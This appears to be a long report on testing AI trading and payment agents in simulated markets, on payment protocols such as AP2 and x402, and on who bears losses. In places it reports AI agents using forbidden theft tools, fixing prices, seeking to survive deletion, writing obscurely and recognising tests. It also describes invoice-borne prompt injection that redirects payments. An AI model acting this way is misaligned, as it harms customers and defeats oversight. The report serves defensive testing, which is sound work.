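Tracing the money requires adding up payments across accounts. Suppose a supplier's agent recommends a new firm in the free text of its invoices. Within an hour, ten customers' agents each pay the new firm $900, and the firm passes $8,000 to the supplier. Each $900 payment is below the limit of $1,000 per payment, so detecting the fraud requires seeing the recommendation, the $9,000 total and the transfer back to the supplier.

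The tester should plant this sequence alongside a harmless one, such as ten customers paying the same electricity company on the first of the month. One group of reviewers should judge both sequences seeing only single payments, and another should judge them with the full record. If an automatic rule stops both sequences, it needs more information, such as how long the payee has existed and where the money goes next.

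## Judging whether the results carry over to real markets

After these tests, the broker has a list of failures: a crash after a false headline, a run on the cash fund, suppliers that keep their prices high, and payments to a fraudulent firm. It then has to decide which to expect when real money is involved.

### Possible, caused or frequent

A sandbox result can support a claim that a failure is possible, that a particular change causes it, or that it will happen a certain number of times a year.

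One well-recorded run can show that a failure is possible, provided that no prompt asked for it and no quirk of the simulation produced it. For example, the vending-machine models agreed on a minimum price, which shows that leading models can fix prices when they compete and can write to one another. The same could happen in any live market that meets both conditions.

Showing that one thing caused another requires paired runs that differ in only one respect. In their sandbox, Wang and Saxena's order freeze cut the average price fall after a false headline from 9.6% to 1.1%. In a real market, its effect would also depend on agents at other firms that have no freeze.

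A claim about frequency also needs facts from outside the sandbox:

expected failures per year = sum over conditions of (times per year the condition arises × chance of failure when it does)

The sandbox estimates only the chance of failure under the conditions it simulates. Suppose a share attracts one convincing false headline a year. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, the headline causes a crash in 2% of runs if 100 agents hold the share and in 92% if 200 do. A broker that can't see how many agents at other firms hold the share could expect anything from one crash in 50 years to nearly one a year. More simulation runs would not narrow this range, because the number of agents holding the share has to come from the live market.

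The chance of failure can also change outside the sandbox. As noted earlier, ChatGPT's prompt and software could cut the tendency of OpenAI's models to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold.

### An auction that people solve and models do not

One way to check a simulated market is to repeat an experiment that economists have already run with people and compare the results. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* repeats a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith with 11 buyers and 11 sellers. The buyers' values and the sellers' costs run from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents, so the competitive price is $2.00 and six trades per round capture all the possible gain. Each trader knows only its own value or cost, yet human traders find the competitive price within a few rounds.

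The researchers ran the market ten times with each of three models from 2026. A run had five rounds, and in each round the software gave randomly chosen agents up to 300 chances to make an offer. The table shows the fifth round. Dispersion is the typical distance of trade prices from $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00.

| Traders | Average price | Dispersion | Trades | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
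| People (1962) | $2.03 | 3.5% | 6 | Not given |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $2.13 | 11.7% | 6.2 | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2.24 | 28.1% | 4.1 | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | $1.82 | 15.6% | 3.5 | 67% |

The best model's final dispersion was about the same as the 11.8% that people had in the first round. The other two models did not improve steadily from round to round.

Most of the trouble came from haggling. The agents usually improved on the standing offer by one cent, and GPT-5.4 agents seldom accepted a price until the gap between the best bid and the best ask had almost closed. Closing a $1 gap in one-cent steps takes about 100 offers, so a round of 300 allows only three such trades. The researchers concede that a longer round might have produced more trades, but they consider slowness a problem in itself because a market that takes longer to settle gives less reliable prices in the meantime.

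The models' figures are averages over ten runs, but the human figures appear to come from a single session, because their trade counts are whole numbers. The size of the gap between people and models is therefore uncertain, though its direction is more certain because decades of later experiments with people have found the same convergence.

This affects the tests for price-fixing. Gemini's average price was 12% above the competitive level even though the agents had no message channel. A tester who saw $2.24 in a market where sellers could talk might attribute that price to their messages. The paper warns against treating either high prices or repeated one-cent undercutting as a sign of collusion without first knowing how the same models trade when they are not colluding. The run without the channel is therefore the proper baseline, and the theoretical competitive price is only a supplement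 to it.

### Bubbles

In asset markets, people do worse than they do in auctions, and some models do better than people. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) used a market in which a share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 each round with equal probability, cash earns 5% interest, and the experimenter buys back every share for 14 at the end. A share bought for 14 pays 0.70 a round on average, the same as 14 in cash would earn, so its fundamental value is 14 throughout and traders have no good reason to pay much more.

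People paid more than the fundamental value of 14. Over 19 human markets of 30 rounds, the average price path was typically about 21 away from that value. The researchers also ran three markets for each of six older models, with 20 copies of the model in each market. The typical gap was 0.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.9 for GPT-4o and 5.1 for GPT-3.5, the largest of the six. (These gaps are the square roots of the squared errors that the paper reports.) Grok-2 produced a small bubble and a crash, and Gemini 1.5 Pro traded well below 14, which the human markets did not do. Henning and colleagues conclude that language models should not replace people in such experiments, even for trial runs.

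Their results could suggest that agents will calm markets down. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested that idea with 15 models and found that it depends on the model. They copied a 2008 experiment in which six participants forecast a price for 50 periods. The software sets the price from the forecasts:

price now = (average forecast of next period's price + 3) ÷ 1.05

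where 3 is the average dividend and 1.05 reflects 5% interest. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 63 ÷ 1.05 = 60, the fundamental value. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is 103 ÷ 1.05 = 98.1, so a mistaken forecast nearly comes true. The formula makes bubbles easy to sustain once traders expect them, though the dividend always pulls the price a little way back.

Five of the six human markets formed a bubble, defined as a price above 300 for at least three periods. Among the models, o3, o3-mini, OLMO-Think and Qwen3-14B formed one in every run, and Qwen3-32B did so in 40% of its runs. Seven other models formed no bubbles but made mostly biased forecasts. Only GPT-5 Mini and two versions of Gemini Flash kept the price at or very near 60.

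Qwen3-14B, a small open model, came closest to the human results, but its bubbles formed in about 7 periods, compared with 16 among people, and the price took about 9 periods to halve after the peak, compared with 3. Someone who used Qwen agents in place of people would get roughly the right number of bubbles but underestimate how fast they burst.

### Using models in place of human traders

The broker's sandbox needs to represent human investors, since they will still hold most of the money in the live market. A language model playing these investors can read the news and explain its trades, but the three experiments do not offer a simple way to correct for how models differ from people. Models were worse than people at finding the price in an auction and often better at valuing an asset. Larger or newer models were not reliably more like people either, and GPT-5.4 mini traded more like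 them than GPT-5.4 did.

A tester can still use model traders if they match people in the behavior that the test depends on, which for a crash test is how fast and how much they sell. The broker has records of how its customers sold after past news, and can fit simple scripted traders to those records as a second version of the human investors. If the crash occurs with both versions, it probably does not depend on how the tester imitated people. If it occurs with only one, the tester has to find out which version sells more like the real customers before using the result.

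### Reading a claim: a town of ten agents

News reports about agent simulations often mix the three kinds of claim. Emergence World is a good case to practise on because it received wide coverage and its makers draw conclusions about finance.

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town with more than 40 locations, where ten agents live for 15 days. Each agent has a role, such as engineer or conflict mediator, and keeps its memory throughout. Agents need energy to survive, vote on proposals in a town hall, and can transfer or steal a currency called compute credits. The researchers ran five such towns, four with a different model each and a fifth with all four models mixed. The crime counts come from *Emergence World*, Emergence AI's own account of the study.

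| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (all dead within 7 days) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (all dead within about 4 days) |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |

The crime totals are misleading because the towns lasted for different lengths of time. Grok's town had 183 crimes in four days and Gemini's had 683 in fifteen, which is about 46 a day in both. In the mixed town, the count rose steeply and then, according to Emergence AI, levelled off when seven of the ten agents died, which left fewer agents to commit crimes. This weakens the suggestion by Akkil and colleagues that the agents may have developed some restraint.

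A "crime" in this study is a successful punch, theft or arson, and the platform supplied a tool for each. The researchers banned these actions in the town's constitution, in the agents' instructions and in the descriptions of the tools. The experiment shows that some models will use a forbidden tool if they have access to it. This matters to a broker whose agents can call a transfer function but are told not to use it above a certain amount. Enforcing a rule in software did work on the same platform, which rejected any vote cast outside the town hall, whatever the agent argued.

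The crime count excludes lying and buying votes because agents do these through ordinary speech, so zero crimes in the Claude town doesn't show that its agents behaved well. They also cast 98% of their 332 votes in favour of the proposals. If such agents had to approve one another's payments, their approval might be weak evidence that a payment was sound.

### The Claude agents that changed

The result most relevant to a mixed network is that Claude agents committed no crimes in their own town, but some took up intimidation and theft in the mixed one. Emergence AI writes that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers and calls safety a property of the ecosystem.

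A model can clearly behave differently among other models, which is a good reason to test the expected mix. But the study does not establish that the agents learned from their peers. A Claude agent in the mixed town may have stolen because thieves had taken the credits it needed to survive. It would then have been responding to scarcity, and might have done the same in a poor town full of honest agents. The mixed town also had fewer Claude agents to support one another.

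A tester could separate these explanations by running three towns on paired seeds. In the first, the Claude agents' neighbours would be other models that steal. In the second, the neighbours would be scripted never to steal. In the third, the neighbours would be honest, but the software would remove as many credits as the thieves took in the first. If Claude agents steal only in the first town, imitation or retaliation is likely. If they also steal in the third, hardship is enough to explain it.

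The researchers ran each set-up "several times" but show one representative run per town. They report that the broad pattern held while the specific numbers varied, but readers cannot tell how much the crime counts varied or whether the Claude town had no crimes in every run. The researchers have released their prompts, logs and configurations, so others can repeat the work.

### From a simulated town to finance

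Emergence AI concludes that neural methods alone cannot reliably constrain agents, so future systems need "formally verified safety architectures". Formal verification proves mathematically that a program always follows a stated rule, such as never sending a payment above $1,000. Tech Monitor reports a call for such guardrails as agents enter finance, telecoms, robotics and vehicles.

The experiment did not test this remedy, because the towns differed only in their models, not in whether their agents had a verified safety layer. None of the study's eleven measures covers market prices, runs or payment fraud. Akkil and colleagues separately argue, based on earlier mathematical work, that a prompt of limited length can draw out any behaviour that a model has some chance of producing, so training alone cannot rule a behaviour out. That argument supports limits outside the model and does not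 depend on the experiment.

The company also has a commercial interest. According to Verdict, the company builds autonomous agents and the systems that coordinate them for business customers, and firms that worry about agents misbehaving may look for a supplier that promises control. This does not make the recommendation wrong. Proofs about a small payment filter are feasible and useful, but the case for them should rest on tests of such filters. The company itself says it does not present its observations as causal claims about the models.

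### The sequel

Emergence World 2 followed in September 2026 and ran seven towns over 16 days. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, reports that the company added staged shocks such as phishing attacks and misinformation. Agents accepted false information from one another without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. When they believed people might shut the experiment down, they looked for ways to survive deletion.

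Staging shocks improves the test, because how agents behave in a calm town is a poor guide to how they behave in a crisis. The broker can borrow the method by sending one agent a false report that the cash fund is about to close and recording how many agents repeat it before any of them checks. However, the accounts of the results come from the company, through the press. Actualno, a Bulgarian news site, reports more than 850,000 model calls and 7.86 million words of conversation, but all those words come from seven towns, so the comparison between models rests on only seven observations. One of those towns, run by Grok, ended on the fourth day when its agents ran out of energy.

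The agents reportedly developed a language that observers found hard to follow. The company's chief executive, Satya Nitta, sees clear evidence that they were trying to be less transparent. But the change differed between models. Agents on GPT-5.5 dropped grammar and shortened their messages, while those on Gemini 3.5 Flash became wordy and used a lot of jargon. Abbreviation can save effort, as it does among people who work together every day, and jargon can build up when models repeat one another's phrases.

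To test for concealment, a tester could tell some groups of agents that people read their messages and tell others that nobody does. Agents that want to hide something should write more obscurely when they expect readers. Unreadable messages are a problem for a payment network even if the agents aren't hiding anything, because reviewers rely on messages to trace fraud. The tester can measure how readable the messages remain by giving reviewers a sample from each week of a long run and counting how many they can explain.

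### Models that know the answer

A model may behave well in a test because it recognises the test. Saxena and colleagues checked for this by searching the agents' written justifications for signs of the 2008 experiment, and by showing each model the instructions and asking it to name the experiment and its main result. Five of the 15 models showed some recognition, but only two of them, o3 and Gemini 3 Flash, showed it in their justifications, so checking the written reasoning alone would have missed the other three.

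All three models that kept the price near its fundamental value were among the five. Memory may therefore have helped their forecasts, but there are reasons to doubt that it explains them fully. The value is easy to work out from the instructions (3 ÷ 0.05 = 60), o3 recognised the experiment and formed bubbles anyway, and no model recalled how high the original bubbles had gone. Saxena and colleagues conclude that memory does not drive their main results. Rerunning the market with a different dividend, interest rate and cover story would test that conclusion directly.

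An agent may suspect that the money is not real even if it does not recognise the particular experiment. The vending-machine agents knew they were in a simulation, so their price-fixing may be weaker evidence of what they would do in a real shop. A tester can run the same market with three versions of the prompt: one that calls it a simulation, one that calls it live and one that says neither. If the results agree, whether the agents believe the market is real probably matters little. If they differ, the tester should report all of them, not just the most reassuring. All three versions need a fully closed network.

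Memory affects backtests even more, because a model's training data may already show which shares rose. The usual protection is to develop an agent on earlier data and test it on later data. Of the 80 studies that Xia and colleagues examined, 50 report doing this. For a language model, the later data must also come from after the model's training ended. Only 48 of the 80 report any control for survivorship, the error of leaving failed companies out of the test.

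### Models that change

Updating a model, or just changing its settings, can reverse a result. OpenAI's o3 formed a bubble in all six of its runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini formed none. Qwen3-14B formed bubbles when it reasoned before answering, but stopped when Saxena and colleagues switched its reasoning off and kept everything else the same. A supplier that shortens a model's reasoning to save money could therefore change how the market behaves without releasing a new model.

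The test report should state the exact model version, reasoning setting and date, and the broker should treat a change in any of them as a new system. The broker can also run the same small set of market situations every day to detect changes the supplier hasn't announced. If the share of agents that sell on a given headline moves from 30% to 60%, the broker knows its crash test is out of date.

### Traders missing from the test

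A sandbox that contains only the broker's own two models leaves out people, older trading programs and other firms' agents. Saxena and colleagues found that such omissions can matter a great deal. They built a market from six different models, only two of which formed bubbles on their own. The market formed a bubble in 52% of 50 runs with the same set-up, sometimes in the second half of a run after a long calm. A tester who stopped early or ran the market only once could easily have reported that it was stable.

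The calm models changed their behaviour when placed among agents prone to bubbles. When the researchers put one Gemini 3 Flash agent among five Qwen3-14B agents, it first forecast 60, then switched to predicting the others' forecasts because it could earn more that way. It earned an average of 536 points per period, compared with 388 for the Qwen agents, and the bubbles became sharper. GPT-5 Mini also switched, but more cautiously. It earned 320 points, and the bubbles in its market took longer to build.

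Henning and colleagues saw a milder version with their older models. They put four copies of each of the six models into one market and ran it three times. Prices stayed near 14 in two runs and formed a noticeable bubble in the other.

The broker's model may therefore ignore a rising price in a single-model test but chase it once enough other traders do. The tester should add scripted trend-followers in growing numbers until the agents start to follow them. The broker has some margin of safety if that happens only when trend-followers do 80% of the trading, but if 20% is enough, the calm result from the closed test is of little use.

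### Wrong speed, wrong depth, wrong enemy

Timing and liquidity alone can determine a result. In the auction, a limit of 300 offers per round helped to determine how much GPT-5.4 traded. In Wang and Saxena's market, 200 agents nearly always caused a crash when liquidity fell during a panic, but never when it stayed constant. A tester should try doubling and halving each such setting. The setting's exact value matters little if the failure occurs throughout that range, but if the failure disappears anywhere in it, the tester has to measure the value in the real market before drawing any conclusion.

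Resistance to attackers is harder to measure because attackers adapt. If the agents reject the same planted invoice fraud 100 times in a row, the test shows only that they can recognise that fraud. A real criminal would change the wording after the first rejection, then the amount, then the payee. The tester can imitate this by giving a separate team a fixed number of attempts and letting it see each outcome. The useful measure is how many attempts the team needs to succeed once. If it needs 40, and each attempt costs a criminal one cent, a criminal would spend 40 cents to get one fraud through. This figure applies only to the team in the test, and a better team might need ten attempts.

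### A validation procedure

Missing trend-followers make a sandbox too calm, a thin simulated market makes it too fragile, and agents that recognize the test could make it either. Because these errors can run in opposite directions, a tester can't simply add them up and correct the result. It is better to make predictions from the sandbox and check how many come true.

1. Choose two well-documented market events. Use one to adjust the simulation and keep the other for checking it.
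2. Change every name, date and price level in the second event, and reword the headlines. Afterwards, ask each model which event it was. If the model can tell, discard the run and disguise the event further.
3. Replay the event and compare several features with the record, at least the depth of the fall, the time to the lowest price and the time to recover. As the Qwen bubbles show, a simulation can get one feature right and others badly wrong.
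4. Write down predictions about the live market, each with a range, and give them to someone outside the team before any live data arrive.
5. Run the agents in shadow mode and compare what they would have done with the predictions.
6. Publish every prediction with its outcome, including the misses.

The predictions should be about ordinary events, because a false headline may not appear for years. An invented example shows how the broker might use them:

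| Prediction (90% range) | Shadow mode | What the broker does |
|---|---|---|
| 55–75% of agents that hold a share sell within five minutes of a profit warning | 31% | Finds that agents looked for a second report first, and adds a search tool to the sandbox |
| The two models choose the same action in 60–80% of cases | 72% | Keeps the assumption |
| The median time from headline to order is 20–40 seconds | 9 seconds | Repeats the crash test at the higher speed |

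If a tester gives 90% ranges for 20 predictions, about 18 of the outcomes should fall within them. If only 12 do, the ranges are too narrow, and the tester's ranges around the crash results probably are too. Twenty predictions about the same week of news are weaker evidence than twenty about separate weeks, because one unusual day can make many of them wrong.

In shadow mode, the agents' orders never reach the market, so they don't move the price and other traders don't react to them. The broker can use this mode to check what each agent decides, how fast, and how often agents agree, but no amount of shadow-mode data will show the feedback that turns those decisions into a crash. To check that feedback, the broker can compare the simulation with its records of large orders people have placed. If a customer once sold 20,000 shares in ten minutes and the price dropped 0.8%, the same sale in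 the sandbox should produce a similar drop.

### Acting before live evidence exists

One view is that simulations should only produce hypotheses about where dangers might lie, because only live data can show whether a danger is real. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* describes its own results as an early step that does not settle whether markets of agents can work. Earlier research gives this view of simulations some support, since experiments with older models suggested that agents would dampen bubbles, and experiments with a wider set of models overturned that finding within about a year.

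Regulators can reply that waiting for live evidence means waiting for a crash. Akkil and colleagues add that an operator must be able to step in before a drift in behaviour becomes irreversible, and that people cannot review every action at the speed of the agents. Emergence AI argues that groups of agents go from order to collapse so suddenly that monitoring may come too late. One published run per town is weak evidence for a general law, although crashes in Wang and Saxena's market also went from almost absent to almost certain when the number of agents doubled.

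Much of the disagreement disappears once the cost of acting is considered. Suppose a control costs $50,000 a year and would prevent a loss of $5 million. It pays for itself if the chance of that loss is above 1% a year. A firm can therefore decide by judging whether the chance is plausibly above 1%, without knowing the true frequency. A failure that appears across many versions of a sandbox is reasonable grounds for thinking it is. Barring agents from trading altogether might cost $3 million a year in lost business, which would be justified only if the chance of the same loss were above 60% a year, and no sandbox can establish that it is that high.

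But a broker that finds no failures in its sandbox cannot conclude that the risk is below 1% and leave out the control, because the test may lack the traders, attackers or news that would have caused a failure.

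## Safeguards before agents can make payments

The broker cannot know how often its agents will pay the wrong person, so its controls have to work even when an agent is mistaken or following a fraudster's instructions. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is one of several new standards for agent payments. Its *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and treats every agent as a potential attacker, so AP2 relies on hard limits rather than on the agent's judgment.

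### One payment, step by step

Suppose a UK customer asks the agent to pay the electricity bill every month, up to £150 each time. If the payment follows AP2, several parties can refuse it before it goes through.

| Step | Who can refuse | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| The customer reads the agent's version of the instruction and signs it | Customer | The agent wrote £1,500 |
| The supplier sends a signed bill, and the agent requests payment | Software that holds the agent's signing key | The agent has already used this permission |
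| The agent asks the customer's wallet provider for a payment credential | Wallet provider or card network | Wrong payee, amount, date or agent |
| The supplier receives the credential | Supplier or its payment processor | The credential belongs to another bill |
| The processor asks the customer's bank for the money | Bank | Suspected fraud, or a need for the customer's confirmation |
| The banks settle | Broker or bank, if it holds the payment first | A late alarm, or an objection from the customer |

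The signed instruction is called a mandate. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol* distinguishes an open mandate, which sets limits for a future purchase, from a closed one, which approves a particular purchase at a particular price. When the customer is away, the agent signs the closed mandate, and the wallet provider compares it with the limits in the open one. The checking software treats any limit it does not recognise as a failure.

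The closed mandate also contains a hash, a short code calculated from the supplier's signed bill. If anyone alters the bill, the code no longer matches it.

### What each control catches

A customer can use AP2's Payment Mandate to restrict the payees, the size, number and timing of payments, and the total budget. A mandate for electricity bills might name one supplier and allow 12 monthly payments of up to £150 each and £1,500 in total. If an attacker plants an instruction to pay another company, the wallet provider will refuse the payment. An inflated bill of £149 from the named supplier would pass every check, so the cap limits that loss but doesn't prevent it.

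An open mandate also specifies the agent's public key. Only the holder of the matching private key can use the mandate, so copying it doesn't help a thief. A fraudster who controls the agent through a planted message can still get it to sign, so AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* suggests that ordinary code check each closed mandate before it is signed.

Budgets are harder to enforce because somebody has to keep a running total. Suppose the customer has £100 of the £1,500 left and the agent sends two £100 requests at once. If the wallet provider checks both before recording either, it approves both. For a one-off purchase, the agent's software must wait for proof that its first request failed before making another, but AP2 lets wallet providers and processors decide whether to reject overlapping requests. Farigate's *What your agent platform must present*, the documentation for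 one AP2 implementation, describes software that records budgets and repeat-payment limits but does not yet enforce them. A tester should send simultaneous requests and count how many are approved.

AP2 also keeps a separate total for each mandate, so a customer who approves five budgets of £200 has put £1,000 at risk. The broker also needs a cap on the whole account. Dakota, a payments company, warns that giving each payee its own allowance creates a similar problem, because adding a payee raises the total the agent can spend. Dakota therefore requires an overall ceiling before anyone can add a payee, and it counts payments that are scheduled but not yet sent toward that ceiling.

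Tests also need to check that programs use the same units for payment limits. AP2 defines the maximum for a single payment as a whole number of cents, but the example beside that definition is 100.50. If one program wrote the £150 limit as 15,000 pence and another read that number as pounds, the second program would allow a payment of £15,000.

Human confirmation can catch a payment that fits the mandate but makes no sense to the customer. Requiring confirmation only above £100 does little by itself, because a fraudster can request £99 several times. The broker should apply the threshold to the day's total and ask the customer to confirm every new payee. The customer should see the payee and amount from the mandate, since the agent's summary may repeat what the fraudster told it.

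A delay before settlement gives the customer and the fraud team time to object. An hour's delay is usually harmless for an electricity bill, but it could make someone miss out on a concert ticket, so the broker can reserve delays for new payees and unusual amounts.

In a dispute, the parties can combine the mandates with signed receipts and recalculate the hashes to show what the customer approved and what the supplier charged. AP2 does not specify how long to keep these records. The broker should store them with the messages and blocked requests that fraud reviewers need.

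### What the current protocols prove

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI developed with the payment company Stripe, relies on a restricted payment token. Under OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, a customer saves a card in ChatGPT, and OpenAI passes the details to the seller's payment processor. The resulting token works only within an allowance, which the protocol's documentation defines by amount, currency, expiry date and merchant. In Checkout.com's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* implementation, the token works only once. Its spending limits come from the AI platform, so it is weaker evidence of the customer's wishes than a statement the customer has signed.

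Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a shop check whether a visitor to its website is an approved agent or an unknown bot. Visa vets each agent and gives it a signing key, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. Visa also checks the agent's signature before releasing a payment credential. A valid signature identifies the agent, but an approved agent can still misunderstand its customer.

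Mastercard worked with Google on Verifiable Intent, which uses signed limits much like AP2's. According to *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a customer's permission lasts between 24 hours and 30 days, while the agent's approval of each payment expires after about five minutes. Software enforces limits on amount and merchant but treats brand, colour and size as background information. If a customer asks for an adult's tennis racket under $300 from a named shop, a child's racket from that shop could therefore pass the automatic checks.

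With x402, an agent can pay a website directly, usually in stablecoins, which are crypto tokens meant to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar. The agent requests a file or service, the website replies with a price, and the agent signs a payment and repeats the request. By April 2026, Coinbase had counted 165 million payments worth about $50 million in total, according to Spark's *x402*. The average payment was about 30 cents, so a rule requiring confirmation of single payments above a set amount would almost never apply, and the cap on the total is the main limit on spending.

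| Protocol | What a valid record shows | What it leaves open | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The payment fell within limits the customer signed | Whether the purchase was sensible; who bears a loss | Version 0.2 |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | The payment fell within the token's allowance | What the customer asked for | Latest version in May 2026 dated 17 April |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | An approved agent made the request | Whether the agent followed its instructions | Live use requires Visa's approval |
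| Mastercard's Verifiable Intent | The amount and merchant fell within signed limits | Product details; how to settle disputes | Draft 0.1 in April 2026 |
| x402 | The wallet's key signed the payment | The customer's wishes; delivery; refunds | Version 2 |

Several of these are still far from routine use. Google has given AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards, for further development. As of 28 July, Lumar (2026), a vendor that tracks such standards, had found no verified use of AP2 in live systems by outside companies. Eco's *ACP Agentic Commerce Protocol explained* reports that OpenAI retired Instant Checkout in March after only about a dozen Shopify merchants had adopted it, although ACP continued. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced that the x402 Foundation began work on 14 July with 40 members. IETF's *x402-lifecycle-fsm* (2026), an individual's draft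 proposal, notes that x402 defines three messages for an exchange but no standard stages before and after it. A broker using x402 therefore has to build its own handling of late, failed and disputed payments.

### Getting the money back

Cards give the customer the best chance of recovering money. The card issuer can take a payment back from the seller's bank through a chargeback, usually within about four months, if the payment was fraudulent or if the goods never arrived or did not match their description. But if an agent orders the wrong size and the seller delivers it, none of these grounds clearly applies, and the customer depends on the shop's returns policy.

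An instant bank transfer reaches the payee in seconds, and the sender's bank generally cannot take it back without the payee's cooperation. Banks in the UK and the euro area check whether the payee's name matches the account before sending. This catches a wrong account number, but not a fraudster who has opened an account in the name on the invoice. Since October 2024, UK banks have been able to hold a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

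A completed stablecoin transfer has no chargeback. Some issuers can freeze tokens at an address, which may stop a thief from spending them but does not automatically return them to the owner. The delay therefore has to come before the agent's wallet signs the transfer, because the broker may have no way to stop the payment afterwards.

How fast the broker must react depends on the payment rail. If agents send £2 million to a fraudster within ten minutes and the broker notices after half an hour, money sent by instant transfer or stablecoin is probably gone. A one-hour hold would have let the broker cancel all the payments. The broker can still dispute card payments, but if the seller has disappeared, the seller's bank or payment processor bears the loss.

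### When every agent stays under its limit

A daily cap of £200 limits how much each customer can lose, but 10,000 agents with that cap can together send £2 million to one payee in a day. One convincing fake supplier could cause this without any agent exceeding its limit, as with the ten $900 payments in the planted fraud.

The protocols' limits do not cover the combined payments that many customers' agents send to the same payee. According to an individual's proposal published by the IETF, Verifiable Intent's existing constraints describe the transaction itself, so they cannot refer to payments by other people's agents. EMVCo, the technical body that manages card-payment specifications, has proposed a shared record of customers' instructions so that different companies can enforce a budget consistently. That could correct one customer's running total, but it would not limit what many customers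 send to the same payee.

The broker can add up its customers' payments to each payee. If it limits each payee less than a month old to £20,000 a day, the fake supplier gets 100 payments of £200 and the other 9,900 wait for review. A fraudster with 100 accounts could still collect £2 million, just as the deceiver in the car market gained by controlling more sellers. The broker therefore also needs a limit on total payments to new payees. If that limit is £100,000 a day, the fraudster can't collect more than that without review, however many accounts they have.

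A separate spending limit for each model helps when a planted instruction works on one model but not another. If the 6,000 agents using one model normally spend £30,000 an hour, the broker could hold their payments once the hourly total reaches £60,000, while the other 4,000 agents continue making payments. This would also delay payments for honest customers whose agents use the affected model. A limit for the whole population is the last defence, since it covers a fraud that works on every model and uses established payees.

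All these limits cause false alarms. Suppose the broker's customers pay 5,000 suppliers, and honest payments exceed each supplier's limit on one day in 100. The broker then has to review about 50 suppliers a day. Raising the limits until honest payments exceed each one on only one day in 10,000 would cut this to one supplier every two days, but a fraudster could take more before the alarm. A population-wide limit that honest payments exceed on one day in 100 would cause only three or four false alarms a year, but these would probably fall on the first of the month, when a delay could make thousands of people late with their rent.

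Because customers share the limit, a fraudster could also use it up by sending money between accounts they control, which would stop everyone else's payments. Agents that know the limit is nearly used up would have a reason to pay early, much like agents withdrawing from a shared fund before it runs out. The broker can reserve part of the limit for long-standing payees and review held payments in random order, so that paying early brings no advantage.

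Asking each customer to confirm is not enough, because each would see only one ordinary £200 payment. The confirmation request should also show how many other agents have recently tried to pay the same new firm, for example 2,000 in the past hour. Each broker sees only its own customers' payments, so the payee's bank, which receives the money from all of them, is better placed to stop a fraud that spreads across several brokers.

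The tester can replay the planted fraud and a normal rent day under each limit, recording the money lost and the legitimate payments delayed. A limit is worth keeping only if the money it saves justifies the delays.

### Who bears the loss

Payment law in the UK, the EU and the US depends heavily on whether the customer authorised a payment. Lawmakers wrote those rules for cases where the customer had either made the payment or not. An agent can make a payment that is neither clearly authorised nor clearly unauthorised, such as paying the right supplier twice while staying within its mandate.

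The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 normally require a bank to refund an unauthorised payment promptly. The customer usually bears at most £35 of the loss, unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. If an agent pays £400 under a £150 mandate, the customer has a strong argument that the payment was unauthorised. A mistaken £140 payment is within the mandate and so looks authorised, and the customer would probably have to recover the money from the payee or the agent's provider. For credit card purchases of items priced above £100 and up to £30,000, section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act makes the lender share responsibility if the seller breaks the contract or misrepresents the item, but it does not cover a mistake by the customer's own agent.

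UK banks must also refund most consumers whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer, under rules that began in October 2024 with a limit of £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost. It is not yet settled whether tricking a customer's AI agent counts as tricking the customer.

The EU's second Payment Services Directive has similar refund rules, which usually limit the customer's share of the loss to €50. A bank's record that somebody used the customer's credentials is not always enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment. For many online payments, the customer also has to approve a specific amount and payee. An open mandate may contain only a maximum amount and a list of shops, and it is unclear when that is specific enough. EU lawmakers reached a provisional deal in November 2025 on the Payment Services Regulation, which would replace the directive.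 The EU's new product liability rules, which apply from December 2026, cover software but not purely financial losses, so they are unlikely to help a customer whose agent only wasted money.

US rules could be less generous to someone who handed over access voluntarily. Regulation E, which covers debit cards and electronic bank transfers, generally treats a payment as authorised if the customer gave the payer the means of access and had not yet told the bank to stop. This exception refers to a "person", and an AI agent is neither a human being nor a company. A court could treat the agent as the customer's tool, attribute its actions to its provider, or find that a payment outside the instructions was unauthorised. For credit cards, federal law caps the customer's liability for unauthorised use at $50, but use by someone with apparent authority does not count as unauthorised. Nearly every state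 has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract even if no person reviewed the deal, so the customer may still owe the seller.

The payment protocols provide evidence for these disputes but do not decide them. American Express has promised that it will in future cover its cardholders for charges caused by an agent's error, if the customer authorised a registered agent and the agent sent Amex the customer's authenticated instructions. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) reports that customers must first try to return the purchase where possible, and that claims may fail if the instruction was subjective, such as a request for the "best" item. Amex has not yet published the full terms, and its system for recording instructions had no live integrations in October 2026.

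Before launch, the broker should settle by contract what it can about who bears losses. It could promise to refund any payment outside the signed limits, since its own software should have refused it, and to share the loss when an agent pays a fraudster within them. The limit on new payees also helps the broker estimate what sharing those losses could cost. If the limit is £100,000 a day, a fraud that relies on new accounts and takes two days to discover could cost at most £200,000.

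## Safeguards before agents can trade

A broker can hold a suspicious payment for an hour, but a share order can execute in a fraction of a second, so trading controls have to stop a bad order before it reaches the exchange. Knight Capital, a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, had controls that acted either too early or too late, and it lost more than $460 million in 2012.

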